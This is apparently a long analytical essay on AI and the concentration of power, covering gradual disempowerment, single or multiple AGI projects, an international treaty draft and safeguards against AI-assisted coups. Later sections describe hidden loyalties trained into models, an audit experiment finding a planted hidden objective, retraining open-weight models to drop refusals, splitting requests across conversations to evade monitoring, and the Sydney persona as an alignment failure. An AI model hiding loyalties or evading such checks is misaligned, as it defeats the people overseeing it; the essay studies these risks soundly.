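Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take one of them or 100,000 to devastate civilisation. If each of the five powers of ten in that range is equally likely, halving the number of destroyers lowers that number by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which reduces the risk by 6 percentage points. A defence that stops 99% of them lowers it by two powers, which reduces the risk by up to 40 points. Stopping nearly all attempts would therefore reduce the risk far more than making people somewhat less destructive.

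In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

### How much AI helps a novice

AI would make the world more vulnerable if it gave many more people the ability to cause a disaster. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The researchers randomly assigned them to use the internet either without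 AI or with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and even that difference could have been due to chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. People with AI also got further through the procedures, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

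Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. But even an effect at the top of the range would increase the number of capable people only from 100 to 260, and raise the yearly chance of disaster in the last row of the table from 0.01% to about 0.03%. AI would have to multiply the number of capable people by ten thousand to get from the last row to the first.

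The five who succeeded without AI are less reassuring, because they show that some beginners can learn this work from the internet in two months if given a laboratory. Outside the trial, a lack of equipment and materials may therefore hold people back more than a lack of advice. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. This safeguard would keep working however good AI became at giving advice, as long as people couldn't get the DNA some other way.

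The trial also provides little evidence about newer models. It used models that are now more than a year old, and the best open-weight models trail the frontier by less than a year, so people can probably already download something about as good. Hong and colleagues found that the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. A model that made fewer such mistakes might help beginners considerably more.

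Hackers don't need a laboratory, so a model's good test results may translate more directly into real ability for them. The UK's AI Security Institute found open-weight models only four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking tests. If that lag holds, hacking skills that only a few companies' models have today will be available to everyone within about half a year. But a software company that gets the strongest model first can use those months to look for weaknesses and repair them, and one repair protects everybody who installs it. Most cyberattacks would also do far less harm than a pandemic, so society could survive many of them, whereas it might not survive a single successful release of a sufficiently bad virus.

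### Why each firm gains by replacing people

Bostrom also describes technologies that give huge numbers of ordinary people an incentive to do slight damage, as with burning fossil fuels. The damage becomes devastating only when it adds up. Competition between owners of AI could cause harm similarly.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same argument as Drago and Laine do about the intelligence curse, but applies it to culture as well as to companies and states. All three serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function, and competition pushes them to use AI instead.

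Suppose two insurers each earn $10 million a year with people deciding on prices, claims and investments. AI would make these decisions faster and at lower cost. If only one insurer adopts it, that insurer takes customers from the other. If both do, competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers, and their profits return to $10 million.

| Profits in millions of dollars | Insurer B keeps people in charge | Insurer B lets AI decide |
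|---|---|---|
| Insurer A keeps people in charge | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 14 |
| Insurer A lets AI decide | A earns 14, B earns 5 | A earns 10, B earns 10 |

Insurer A gains $4 million by switching to AI if B keeps its people, and $5 million if B switches too. A therefore switches whatever B does, and B does the same. Both end up with the profits they started with, and their customers pay less, which is how competition is supposed to work. But the employees lose their jobs and, with them, the power to refuse an order or go on strike. This matters little at two insurers, but if it happens everywhere, the customers who enjoy cheap insurance lose the same power at their own workplaces.

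Wide ownership of AI strengthens the pressure to replace people with it. A monopolist could choose to keep its staff, out of kindness, and still make a profit, but an insurer with 500 rivals could not. The insurers couldn't easily agree to keep people in charge either, since each would gain by breaking the agreement.

A government could change the outcome with a $6 million tax on letting AI decide, because each insurer would then earn more by keeping people in charge, whatever the other did. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value such a restriction sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it. A foreign insurer that didn't pay the tax could also take the business. If only some countries restricted AI, the countries whose people had the least influence might end up with the strongest economies.

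Two other pressures would push firms towards AI even when it was no better than a person. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but not for software. The expectation that AI will replace workers can also lead employers to adopt it. If medical students avoid radiology because they expect AI to take over in ten years, hospitals will then have too few radiologists and will have to use AI, even if it is mediocre.

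### States and culture

Governments compete as well. A country that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind one that uses AI instead. AI officials could apply new rules almost instantly and would not build up power of their own. Citizens might get less corruption and better services. They could still vote, but the politicians they elected would depend on AI for advice on what was possible and to draft laws that few people understood.

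In culture, AI appeals to people because it offers things they are short of, such as patience and affection. Many people already describe AI systems as close friends, and AI can make songs or stories to fit one person's taste for very little money. Kulveit and colleagues think of ideas as competing to spread. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, which has limited the harm they could do. A sect that starves its members, for example, eventually has no one left to spread its beliefs. An idea that machines write, recommend and repeat could keep spreading however much it hurt people.

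Microsoft's Bing chatbot provides a small example of how one AI's behavior can spread to others. In early 2023 it sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and even a model from another company would slip into a similar persona after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm. Nobody had asked for the persona, so it was also a failure of alignment, and the argument about concentrated control assumes such failures don't happen. But machines could copy a slogan in the same way, even if the AI that first produced it was following somebody's orders.

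Kulveit and colleagues think that, at worst, people could lose even their basic necessities because AI systems outcompeted them for land, energy and raw materials. They also consider AI systems that effectively own themselves. But if AI systems obey their owners, some person decides what each system buys, and people who can't afford land are losing it to other people. Under that assumption, gradual disempowerment takes control away from most people and leaves it with the owners and officials whose systems outcompeted the others.

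### Why the remedies get in one another's way

People who lost influence in one area could try to regain it through another, as voters do when they ask the state to restrain companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would become harder.

| Where people have lost influence | What they might do | Why it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | Have the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income | People become dependent on the state, which no longer depends on taxes from their work |
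| Culture | Have the state regulate what AI systems produce and recommend | The state gains power over what people hear and believe |
| The state | Give voters more direct control | Whoever shapes what voters believe gains more power over the state |

Companies would meanwhile use their growing profits to influence laws and public opinion, and friendlier laws would increase their profits further. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing both governments and attitudes to smoking. This delayed regulation but didn't prevent it, and many countries eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned smoking in public buildings. Doctors, journalists and judges could oppose the industry because they didn't need cigarettes to do their work. They might find it harder to oppose AI companies if they relied on AI for research and drafting.

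This part of the argument describes possible effects without measuring them. An income from the state makes people more dependent on it, but dependent people can still have political influence, as pensioners do. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability of their own, but they quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who puts the chance of human extinction through a gradual transfer of control to AI at 50%. That is one person's judgement about a more extreme outcome.

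### How wide access can turn back into concentration

Starting with many owners of AI doesn't guarantee that there will still be many later. Suppose that 1,024 equally strong firms compete, and that every two years each surviving firm either takes over a rival or is taken over. After ten rounds, or 20 years, one firm is left. Luck alone could decide each takeover, so this could happen even if no firm had better technology than the rest. Competition authorities exist to prevent this kind of concentration, but the firms that survived the early rounds would have more money to lobby against them.

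Kulveit and colleagues mention Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital doesn't protect anyone's power when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Fast change may therefore prevent any one family or company from keeping power, but everyone else gains little if power only moves from one small group to another.

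A disaster could concentrate control again much faster. Bostrom expects that if a few great cities were destroyed, most people would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters in the world, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners, or one person in 10,000. Everyone else might well accept this, especially since they wouldn't be the ones imprisoned.

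People might also accept constant surveillance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. If this cost $140 per person a year, covering everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. The same system would be ideal for suppressing dissent. It might also make more people want to cause destruction, although that effect would have to be very large to outweigh the attacks prevented. If surveillance doubled the number of attempts by the million people capable of causing a disaster but stopped 99% of them, the yearly chance of disaster would still fall from 63% to 2%.

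Governments might not wait for a disaster. Bostrom notes that such a system would take many years to build, while an attack might come with only days of warning. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He concedes that even this would make oppression more likely, because a later government could switch it on. He also observes that one dominant superpower imposing the necessary controls on everyone else would be enough to prevent devastation. Bostrom doesn't recommend this or judge whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers. But his argument shows how easily the fear of misuse becomes a case for concentrated control, which fits Sam Altman's worry that frightened people might trade away their liberty for safety.

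Many smaller crises might have a similar effect. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that each emergency takes money and experts away from long-term work, until officials can neither manage without AI nor question its recommendations. In the paper's simulation, people lose the ability to recover control after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with common safeguards. These figures come from the model's assumptions and aren't evidence of how long real governments would take. The mechanism is still believable, because a ministry that spends every year dealing with cyberattacks has little time to train people who could check its software.

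### Slow adoption and better defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, dispute both dangers in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can make much use of it. They would rather make society resilient to misuse than try to keep malicious people from getting AI. Email providers, for example, can filter fraudulent messages whether or not AI wrote them.

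Slow adoption is a good reply to the argument about competition. The insurers in the table might need twenty years to reorganise, which would give voters and unions time to see what was happening. But it is a much weaker reply to the argument about misuse, because a criminal can start using a new model the day it is released, without waiting for an organisation to approve it. Slow adoption may even make misuse more harmful if hospitals and power companies take years to install defences that use AI.

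Several mediocre defences can combine to provide strong resilience. If screening of DNA orders, monitoring of laboratories and ordinary police work each stopped 80% of attempts independently of the others, together they would stop 99.2%. They would do worse if one trick, such as stealing an approved laboratory's identity, could defeat all of them. Layered defences work best against hacking and fraud, because society can recover from the attacks that get through. They are less reassuring if a single successful attack could kill millions of people.

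### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' contain only feedback that makes things worse. In these accounts, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. People respond to what they expect from AI as well as to what it has already done to them, so a widespread fear of losing work could produce strikes, new parties or bans long before most jobs were gone. Jedlička calls such a sudden break in society, caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, a "social singularity".

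There are already small signs of resistance, such as the local opposition that has helped stop some American data-centre projects. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, but argue that resistance would get harder as companies gained influence and governments needed people less. That explains why late resistance might fail, but not why people would wait so long. Resistance might also end badly for most people. Jedlička expects major social conflict, and a government that feared it might use the same emergency powers it would want after an attack.

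### If every AI obeyed its user

Kulveit and colleagues say that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. But people with obedient, very capable AI advisers should be able to defend their interests better than they can now. An adviser could read every bill before parliament, explain how each would affect the user, and help them organise a boycott or negotiate with an employer. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list AI delegates that speak for people as a possible remedy.

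How much AI advisers would help depends on why people are losing influence. Some losses would harm nearly everybody, and good advisers could help prevent those. For example, if all the insurers and their staff wanted to keep people in charge of certain decisions, their AI systems could draft an agreement, check that each side kept it and identify the foreign firms that had to join. But sometimes one side gains from the change. A shareholder's obedient AI would tell her that replacing the staff would raise her income, and a clerk's would truthfully tell him that he has nothing left to bargain with. Both systems would be working as intended, but neither could make her willing to give up any of that income.

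Their advisers may not be equally strong either, even if everybody has the same model, because the company can afford to run many more copies than the clerk can.

But relying on AI isn't the same as losing power to it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate a task may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A tax office that uses AI for every assessment is fairly safe if it can switch to another supplier within a month and still employs people who can tell when an assessment is wrong. If it has dismissed those people and only one company's system can read its records, it can no longer refuse most of what the company asks for, even though the system has followed every instruction.

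## One project, several, or an international one

Governments can influence how many AI suppliers there are, and therefore whether a tax office, for example, can switch to another one. They could merge the frontier developers into a single project, keep them apart, or build AI jointly with other countries. A single project would make it easier to keep dangerous models away from criminals but would give more power to whoever ran it.

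### Altman's three endgames

The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI, Including One Where a Single Firm* reports that in October 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about three ways the AI race might end. In the first, described in Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026), a global authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would audit the most powerful systems before release and control the world's use of compute. In the second, the main developers would merge or do their frontier research in one shared laboratory like CERN, the European centre for nuclear research. In the third, one company would build self-improving AI first and become rich enough to cut its rivals off from chips.

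Altman prefers the first. He called the second the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the third the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He said of the third, "Obviously I think that one's terrible," according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. Neither name fits well. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test models before release, not a merger, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). Yudkowsky did write in 2022 about burning all GPUs (the chips that train AI), but he said he wasn't recommending it and was only illustrating how much power it would take to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI.

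A global authority would build no AI of its own, so anyone who took it over would not gain a machine workforce. But it might do little about concentration, since it could certify the same few companies' systems year after year. Meta and Nvidia make a similar complaint about a self-regulatory body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up. They say it would protect the three largest developers from smaller competitors. The authority would also depend on governments letting its inspectors in. North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. A country with enough chips might build dangerous AI in much less time.

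Huxiu reports that Altman also told his staff OpenAI must not fall behind while companies and governments negotiated. Every other developer can make the same argument. Altman's list leaves out the possibility that the present competition continues, which may be the most likely outcome.

### Should America have one project?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, considers whether the US government should merge the Western developers or shut down all but the leading one. A single project would have no Western rival to beat and therefore less reason to neglect safety. But regulation could also slow a race between several companies, and competition encourages companies to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research to appear more responsible.

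The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose American companies are two years from AGI and China is two and a half. A single American project that pooled the companies' chips might get there in 18 months, which would double the American lead to a year. The project would then have time to pause and make its systems safer. But if China pooled its chips and also saved six months, the lead would be back to six months, and both countries would have AGI half a year earlier.

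A single project might also be slower, because it would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. Davidson and Hadshar treat this as a possible drawback, but a reader replied that slower progress was the most important argument for centralising. Other readers disagreed about whether centralising slows research. One blamed the slow progress of fusion power on decades of funding only one type of reactor, while another thought the cause was a lack of good enough magnets and electronics.

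A single project could spend more on protecting its model weights and would probably get the government's best security help, but it would also be a more attractive target. One reader imagined that spies have a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If they have the same chance against each of three projects, they have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Even if dividing their efforts reduces the chance to 33% per project, their chance of at least one success is 70%. For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance for each would have to fall to about 21%.

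This calculation assumes that the three attempts are independent. If one method of attack either works everywhere or fails everywhere, three projects are no easier to steal from than one. Davidson and Hadshar think the US government could give two to five projects very strong protection, and that security only needs to be good enough, not the best possible. They add that a centralised project could give spies more people to target. For example, three companies with 100 employees each might become a government project with 1,000.

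Their main worry is concentration of power. A single project would have no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct, and no commercial need to sell its best systems to anyone. It would probably also work more closely with the White House, because the president could give one project more attention than he could give each of five. Companies that face competition have to sell good products to survive. Laws could require a single project to sell access and submit to checks, but they would work only as long as somebody enforced them.

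Davidson and Hadshar conclude that centralising is probably harmful on balance, mainly because of this concentration of power. They are very uncertain about this, but more confident that nobody should be sure centralising would be good. They put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many other researchers' estimates. Someone who thought that risk was 50% might accept more concentration to reduce it.

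### More projects, more chances to go wrong

In the longest objection in the comments, a reader compares each AGI project to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some catastrophic balls. More projects mean more draws, and a safe system may not be able to protect anyone from a dangerous one built three months later. Davidson and Hadshar reply that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that one responsible developer could save the rest by finding a solution and sharing it. The reader doubts that companies would share such valuable knowledge with competitors.

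If AI systems obey the people in charge of them, the remaining danger is that those people will use them to seize power. Suppose each project's head has an independent 5% chance of trying. The chance of at least one attempt is then 5% with one project and 23% with five. If the head of a sole project would always succeed, five projects are safer only if rivals and the government defeat nearly four out of five attempts. That is plausible when the projects are evenly matched, but much less so when one is far ahead.

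Later in the discussion, a defender of several projects still thought that two were probably better than one, but also probably better than six. This is a reasonable compromise if having at least one strong rival provides most of the protection and each further rival adds to the pressure to race.

Davidson and Hadshar disagree with those who think the choice is pointless because one project will win anyway. If training a model costs each developer $10 billion and the market brings in $25 billion, two developers can share it and both make a profit, though three can't. They think regulators could also limit the leader's advantage by making it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

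That rule would have to be stricter to make much difference. A tenfold gap in compute corresponds to about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to the relation Cunningham and colleagues use. The best open-weight models were only about 8 points behind the frontier in early 2026, so rivals could already download a better model than the rule would entitle them to buy. The rule would matter if the leader pulled much further ahead, but by then a 15-point gap might be enough to decide a conflict.

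### A monopoly on training only

Davidson and Hadshar suggest a design between one project and several. A single body would handle only pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model, and safety testing. It would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell services. It could not sell services itself or use its models to influence politics. Western developers would then not race each other to train the biggest model, and customers would still have a choice of services.

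Many countries organise electricity in a similar way, with a monopoly that runs the power lines and competing companies that sell the electricity. But a grid company gains little political power from the electricity it carries. The training body would have the strongest models before anyone else, and it would need some of them to do AI research. An inspector would have to make sure that the models used for this research weren't also used to plan a coup.

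If five companies built on the same model, a hidden loyalty that survived their changes would also end up in all five companies' products. The companies would have a strong commercial reason to look for one, and could compare what they found. But they would depend on the body for their next model, so a company that complained might worry about receiving it last. To prevent that, the law would need to guarantee every company the same model on the same day.

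Limiting the body's control to pre-training might not stop the race either. If the companies could improve the models just as much through further training, they would compete to do that, and the body would have to limit their compute too. It would then control much more of the industry than the design intended.

A parliament, a court and several companies with their own experts could probably keep the head of such a body in check while its models were only slightly better than everyone else's. But the design has no safeguard against a president who controlled both the body and its inspectors, and nonplus estimates that heads of government account for more than half of the risk. Davidson and Hadshar say they have seen no plan for a centralised project with safeguards that look close to strong enough.

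### A coalition of democracies

A project run by several governments would be harder for one president to control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues for such a project, assuming a large intelligence explosion in which AI is aligned. The first project to build AGI might then quickly become so much more powerful than everyone else that its governing board would in effect be a world government. A company's board was not designed to govern the world, and a single country might become a dictatorship. In a coalition, the other members could resist if one of them turned authoritarian.

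Forethought favours a coalition of democracies over a project that includes every country. It doubts that the United States would give up enough power for a global project. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by a strongman or by the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Forethought also argues that representing 100 million people instead of one ruler increases moral diversity by eight orders of magnitude, while expanding from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more.

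By this measure, replacing a dictator with a committee of 100 people is an improvement of two orders of magnitude, slightly more than extending representation from 100 million people to all of humanity. That may fairly reflect how many moral views the rulers would consider, but not how many people have a say. Someone in Lagos would gain little from a coalition's diversity if Nigeria had no vote in it.

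Each member would have a fixed number of votes, so that a country couldn't gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens or using robots to raise children. The votes would also be weighted, because one vote per country would give each person in about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much influence as an American.

### The draft treaty

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* turns these ideas into a draft treaty. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations,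 only about twice as many as xAI used for Grok 4.

The United States would have 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would together have 15%. Countries in good standing, meaning those that had not attacked members or trained large models without permission, would get 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies would get none. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what limits to place on its behaviour, would need two-thirds. The United States and all eight other founders would have just enough votes for this, with 67%.

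If companies bought the whole 23% and the draft treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would have 67.5% of the votes and could make even the major decisions alone. Forethought's summary of the plan also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty leaves out that condition.

The physical safeguards may matter more than the votes. Half the computing power would be outside the United States. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could disable the data centres, and each country would hold part of the encrypted model weights. But someone has to put the parts together to run the model, and American soldiers could seize the data centres in the United States. One of the nine leaders might also use a switch recklessly. If each had a 2% chance of doing so in any year, the chance that at least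 one did would be 17%. Forethought mentions a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips.

The United States would share the costs and secure its supply of chips by joining an international project. Its partners could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or to build a rival project, as European countries did with Airbus. These threats are more believable if the partner governments expect an intelligence explosion, because they would then fear losing nearly all their influence. But a US president who expected one might want sole control even more.

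Countries outside the project would receive part of the profits, access to some models and promises that members would respect their sovereignty. If the project made $1 trillion a year, the 10% for countries in good standing would come to about $12 per person worldwide. The promises would probably be worth more than the money, but only if outsiders could enforce them. Members would control the strongest AI and most of the chip supply chain, so a coalition may be even harder for outsiders to resist than a single country.

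The arrangement would end by 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever came first, and members would then negotiate a permanent one. By then they would have had five years of advice from very capable AI. But a time limit helps only if the other parties are still strong enough to insist on it, and members would have had those same five years to become much stronger than everyone else. The United States could also refuse any change it disliked.

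Forethought tentatively favors the international project, but has become more hesitant because an intelligence explosion may be fairly mild and ordinary commercial incentives may solve alignment. If a leading project wouldn't become a world government anyway, giving it a monopoly creates much of the danger that the treaty is supposed to control. Davidson and Hadshar differ from Forethought mostly because they think regulators could keep the leader from getting far enough ahead to become a world government.

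Including China as an equal partner would do more to stop the race, since no government can regulate both countries' companies. But Davidson and Hadshar think the two countries are very unlikely to agree to this. One reader added that spies would take the shared project's findings back to secret national projects.

### Barak's case against any monopoly

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, opposes even a temporary monopoly. In *All Watched Over* (July 2026), he argues that no government, safety-conscious company or benevolent AI should be in sole charge. He wants advanced AI to be available beyond the government and a few laboratories, and he wants developers to build the division of power into AI from the start. He thinks that centralising control first may never lead to a decentralised future, just as bloody revolutions often end in authoritarian rule.

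Barak accepts that the risks are real. But he notes that there were also real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, and real terrorists when American intelligence agencies expanded their surveillance, and that in hindsight the results didn't justify the loss of freedom. He wants people to judge safeguards by evidence about both the danger and how well the safeguards work. A restriction on one dangerous use could pass this test more easily than a rule barring the public from strong models altogether.

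This is a good argument against panic, but it works only if society survives long enough to learn from its mistakes. No spy or terrorist of those years could have killed a tenth of humanity. If a single release of a virus might do so, waiting for evidence could be a terrible mistake. Barak also gives no plan for how many developers there should be or who would pay for them. He admires the hobbyists who helped replace IBM's huge computers with personal ones, yet he expects AI systems to keep getting larger and more expensive.

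### Not building superintelligence yet

If every way of organising the work looks dangerous, governments could forbid anyone to build superintelligence until they had agreed on who would control it and how people would share the benefits. Antena 3 reports that Yudkowsky called in 2023 for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. He mainly fears that it would kill everyone. But even if the machines were perfectly obedient, a halt would give countries time to build institutions before anyone became too powerful to be bound by them.

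To enforce a ban, governments would need to know who had large numbers of chips, and a secret project could gain a decisive lead over everyone who had stopped. Enforcement would also get harder. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁷ calculations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in five years, less than DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The ban would therefore have to cover smaller and smaller training runs, or some of the research that reduces the compute needed for training.

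A reader of Davidson and Hadshar classed a global ban as centralised control, though it could be democratic. Its enforcers would have power over the chip industry and might be tempted to exempt their own governments. But they would not have superintelligence, so other states could resist them by ordinary means, which is a substantial advantage over any arrangement in which the people in charge already have it.

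A halt would not prevent every harm the argument describes, because AI can replace many workers without being superintelligent. Firms would keep automating with the models they had, and governments could still come to depend less on their citizens. A halt would also delay any cures that superintelligence might have found. A ban that lasts "until these questions are settled" might never end, since people still disagree about how to share land, so it would need an end date or a vote to lift it.

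### Comparing the options

None of these arrangements can guarantee that the world avoids both domination and disaster, and they would fail in different ways.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can stop them | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several regulated companies | Company heads, within the law | Governments, courts and rivals | They neglect safety in a race, or one company gets far ahead |
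| One national project | Its head and the head of government | Courts and parliament, while officials still obey them | A few people control the country's only frontier AI |
| Training-only monopoly | One body trains models, and companies decide how to use them | Government inspectors, and companies that find faults | The body uses its best models for itself, or hides a loyalty in everyone's |
| Coalition of democracies | The United States on most matters, two-thirds of votes on major ones | Other founders, through votes and switches | One member seizes the project, or the coalition dominates everyone else |
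| Global authority | Developers, within the authority's limits | The authority, where states admit inspectors | A state expels the inspectors and races ahead |
| Shared laboratory | Its governing board | The governments or companies that fund it | The board's errors affect everyone, with no rival to correct them |
| One dominant company | Its chief executive | Perhaps nobody | Everyone else depends on the company's goodwill |
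| Wide access without a monopoly | Many developers and users | Courts, voters and rivals, but nobody can recall published weights | Someone causes a disaster, or a few owners buy up the rest |
| Halt | Governments that agree to a ban | Any state strong enough to defy it | A secret project gains a long lead |

A government could merge several AI companies later more easily than it could break up a single project, which may by then be more powerful than the government itself. This favours keeping several developers for now, as long as governments can still restrain the leading developer.

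An intelligence explosion could leave only months to act. Forethought expects that a government would then take over the leading company hastily and without involving other countries. It therefore recommends working out the best version of an international project in advance, in case political opinion changes suddenly. Governments could do this while the companies kept competing, and they would at least have a better treaty to sign than one president's staff could write in a week.

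## Rules and checks against using AI to take power

Someone who runs an AI developer or governs a country could try to use AI systems to take power, whether the country has one developer or six. Safeguards can be built into the AI system, the company that trains it, or the state that uses it. Many share the weakness that the person they restrain may be able to switch them off.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

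In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. They define AI agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as a human expert. An agent in a tax office, for example, would carry out a minister's policy on inheritance tax but refuse to forge evidence against his opponents. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". They worry particularly about government, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits.

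Earlier proposals of this kind had programmers translate a few laws into computer code, which works for a speed limit but not for a ban on unreasonable searches. Today's models can read ordinary legal language with some reliability. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to look up the relevant law, track changes to it and consult lawyers in hard cases. They also want the law to impose duties directly on the agents. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this the proposal's central innovation, because an agent would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

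The law is in one respect a better standard than a company's own idea of good behaviour, because elected legislatures write it and courts interpret it in public. But a law-following system would stop only illegal takeovers. A leader with a loyal parliament could change the law first, and in a dictatorship the system would enforce the dictator's laws. Forethought adds that some preparations for a coup, such as training a hidden loyalty into a model, may not be illegal, so developers would have to forbid them separately.

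When the law is in dispute, an AI system could wait for a court to decide. Suppose a president orders police robots to close parliament, and the speaker calls the order unconstitutional. If the president turned out to be right, waiting would have delayed the order by only a day or two, whereas closing parliament might be impossible to reverse. The same rule would be disastrous during a missile attack, so somebody would have to decide in advance which orders can wait. Even supporters such as O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call the idea only "plausibly desirable".

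Leading developers already instruct their agents to follow the law, according to O'Keefe and colleagues, and some have also written rules about power. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In the constitution published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. Such refusals would replace some of the protection that disobedient soldiers and officials provide today. But each company can rewrite its own document, and either could secretly train another model on different rules.

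Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to drop its refusals, so refusals are a very weak safeguard for open-weight models. Forethought notes that technical staff inside a company often retrain models for research, and that any of this work could produce a model that no longer refuses. A plotter could also hide the purpose of a request by splitting it across conversations. One might cover army officers' debts, another the layout of a broadcasting centre and a third the law on states of emergency. Forethought therefore wants developers to log conversations and look for patterns across them. A developer could also use those logs to learn a great deal about its customers, some of whom might be its political opponents.

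### Checks inside the company

Forethought wants security strong enough to stop even a chief executive from using an unrestricted model or tampering with a model's training. Several people would have to approve access to an unrestricted model, and separate teams would handle different stages of development. After training, the company would store a digital fingerprint of the weights in several places. This would make later changes to the weights easy to detect, but not a loyalty that someone had planted earlier.

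How well joint approval works depends on who chooses the approvers. If three people must agree to an improper request, and each has a 20% chance of giving in, the request succeeds 0.8% of the time. If the chief executive picks three friends who each have a 90% chance of giving in, it succeeds 73% of the time.

Auditors looking for loyalties planted during training need much more than a chance to question the finished model. Forethought recommends letting them see the model's internal workings, its training data, and ideally the training code and its history of changes. In a 2025 experiment that Forethought wants others to build on, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a hidden objective into a model and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the weights or training data, failed. The result is encouraging, but a chief executive with thousands of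 AI engineers could hide a loyalty far more carefully than Marks and his colleagues did.

Staff who discover a plan to use AI to take power need a secure way to report it and protection from retaliation. Forethought suggests that AI systems in sensitive jobs should also alert independent outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup. If a system handled 100 million requests a day and sent a false alert once per million requests, investigators would have 100 false alerts to check every day. They could manage that many, although each one might mean accusing an innocent person of treason.

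Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that safeguards which cost little and have a convincing justification would be harder to remove. An executive who abolished the audits would have to justify the decision only if the company still employed people who would question it. Forethought wants human teams to keep control of the different stages of development even after AI could do all the work.

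### Checks inside the state

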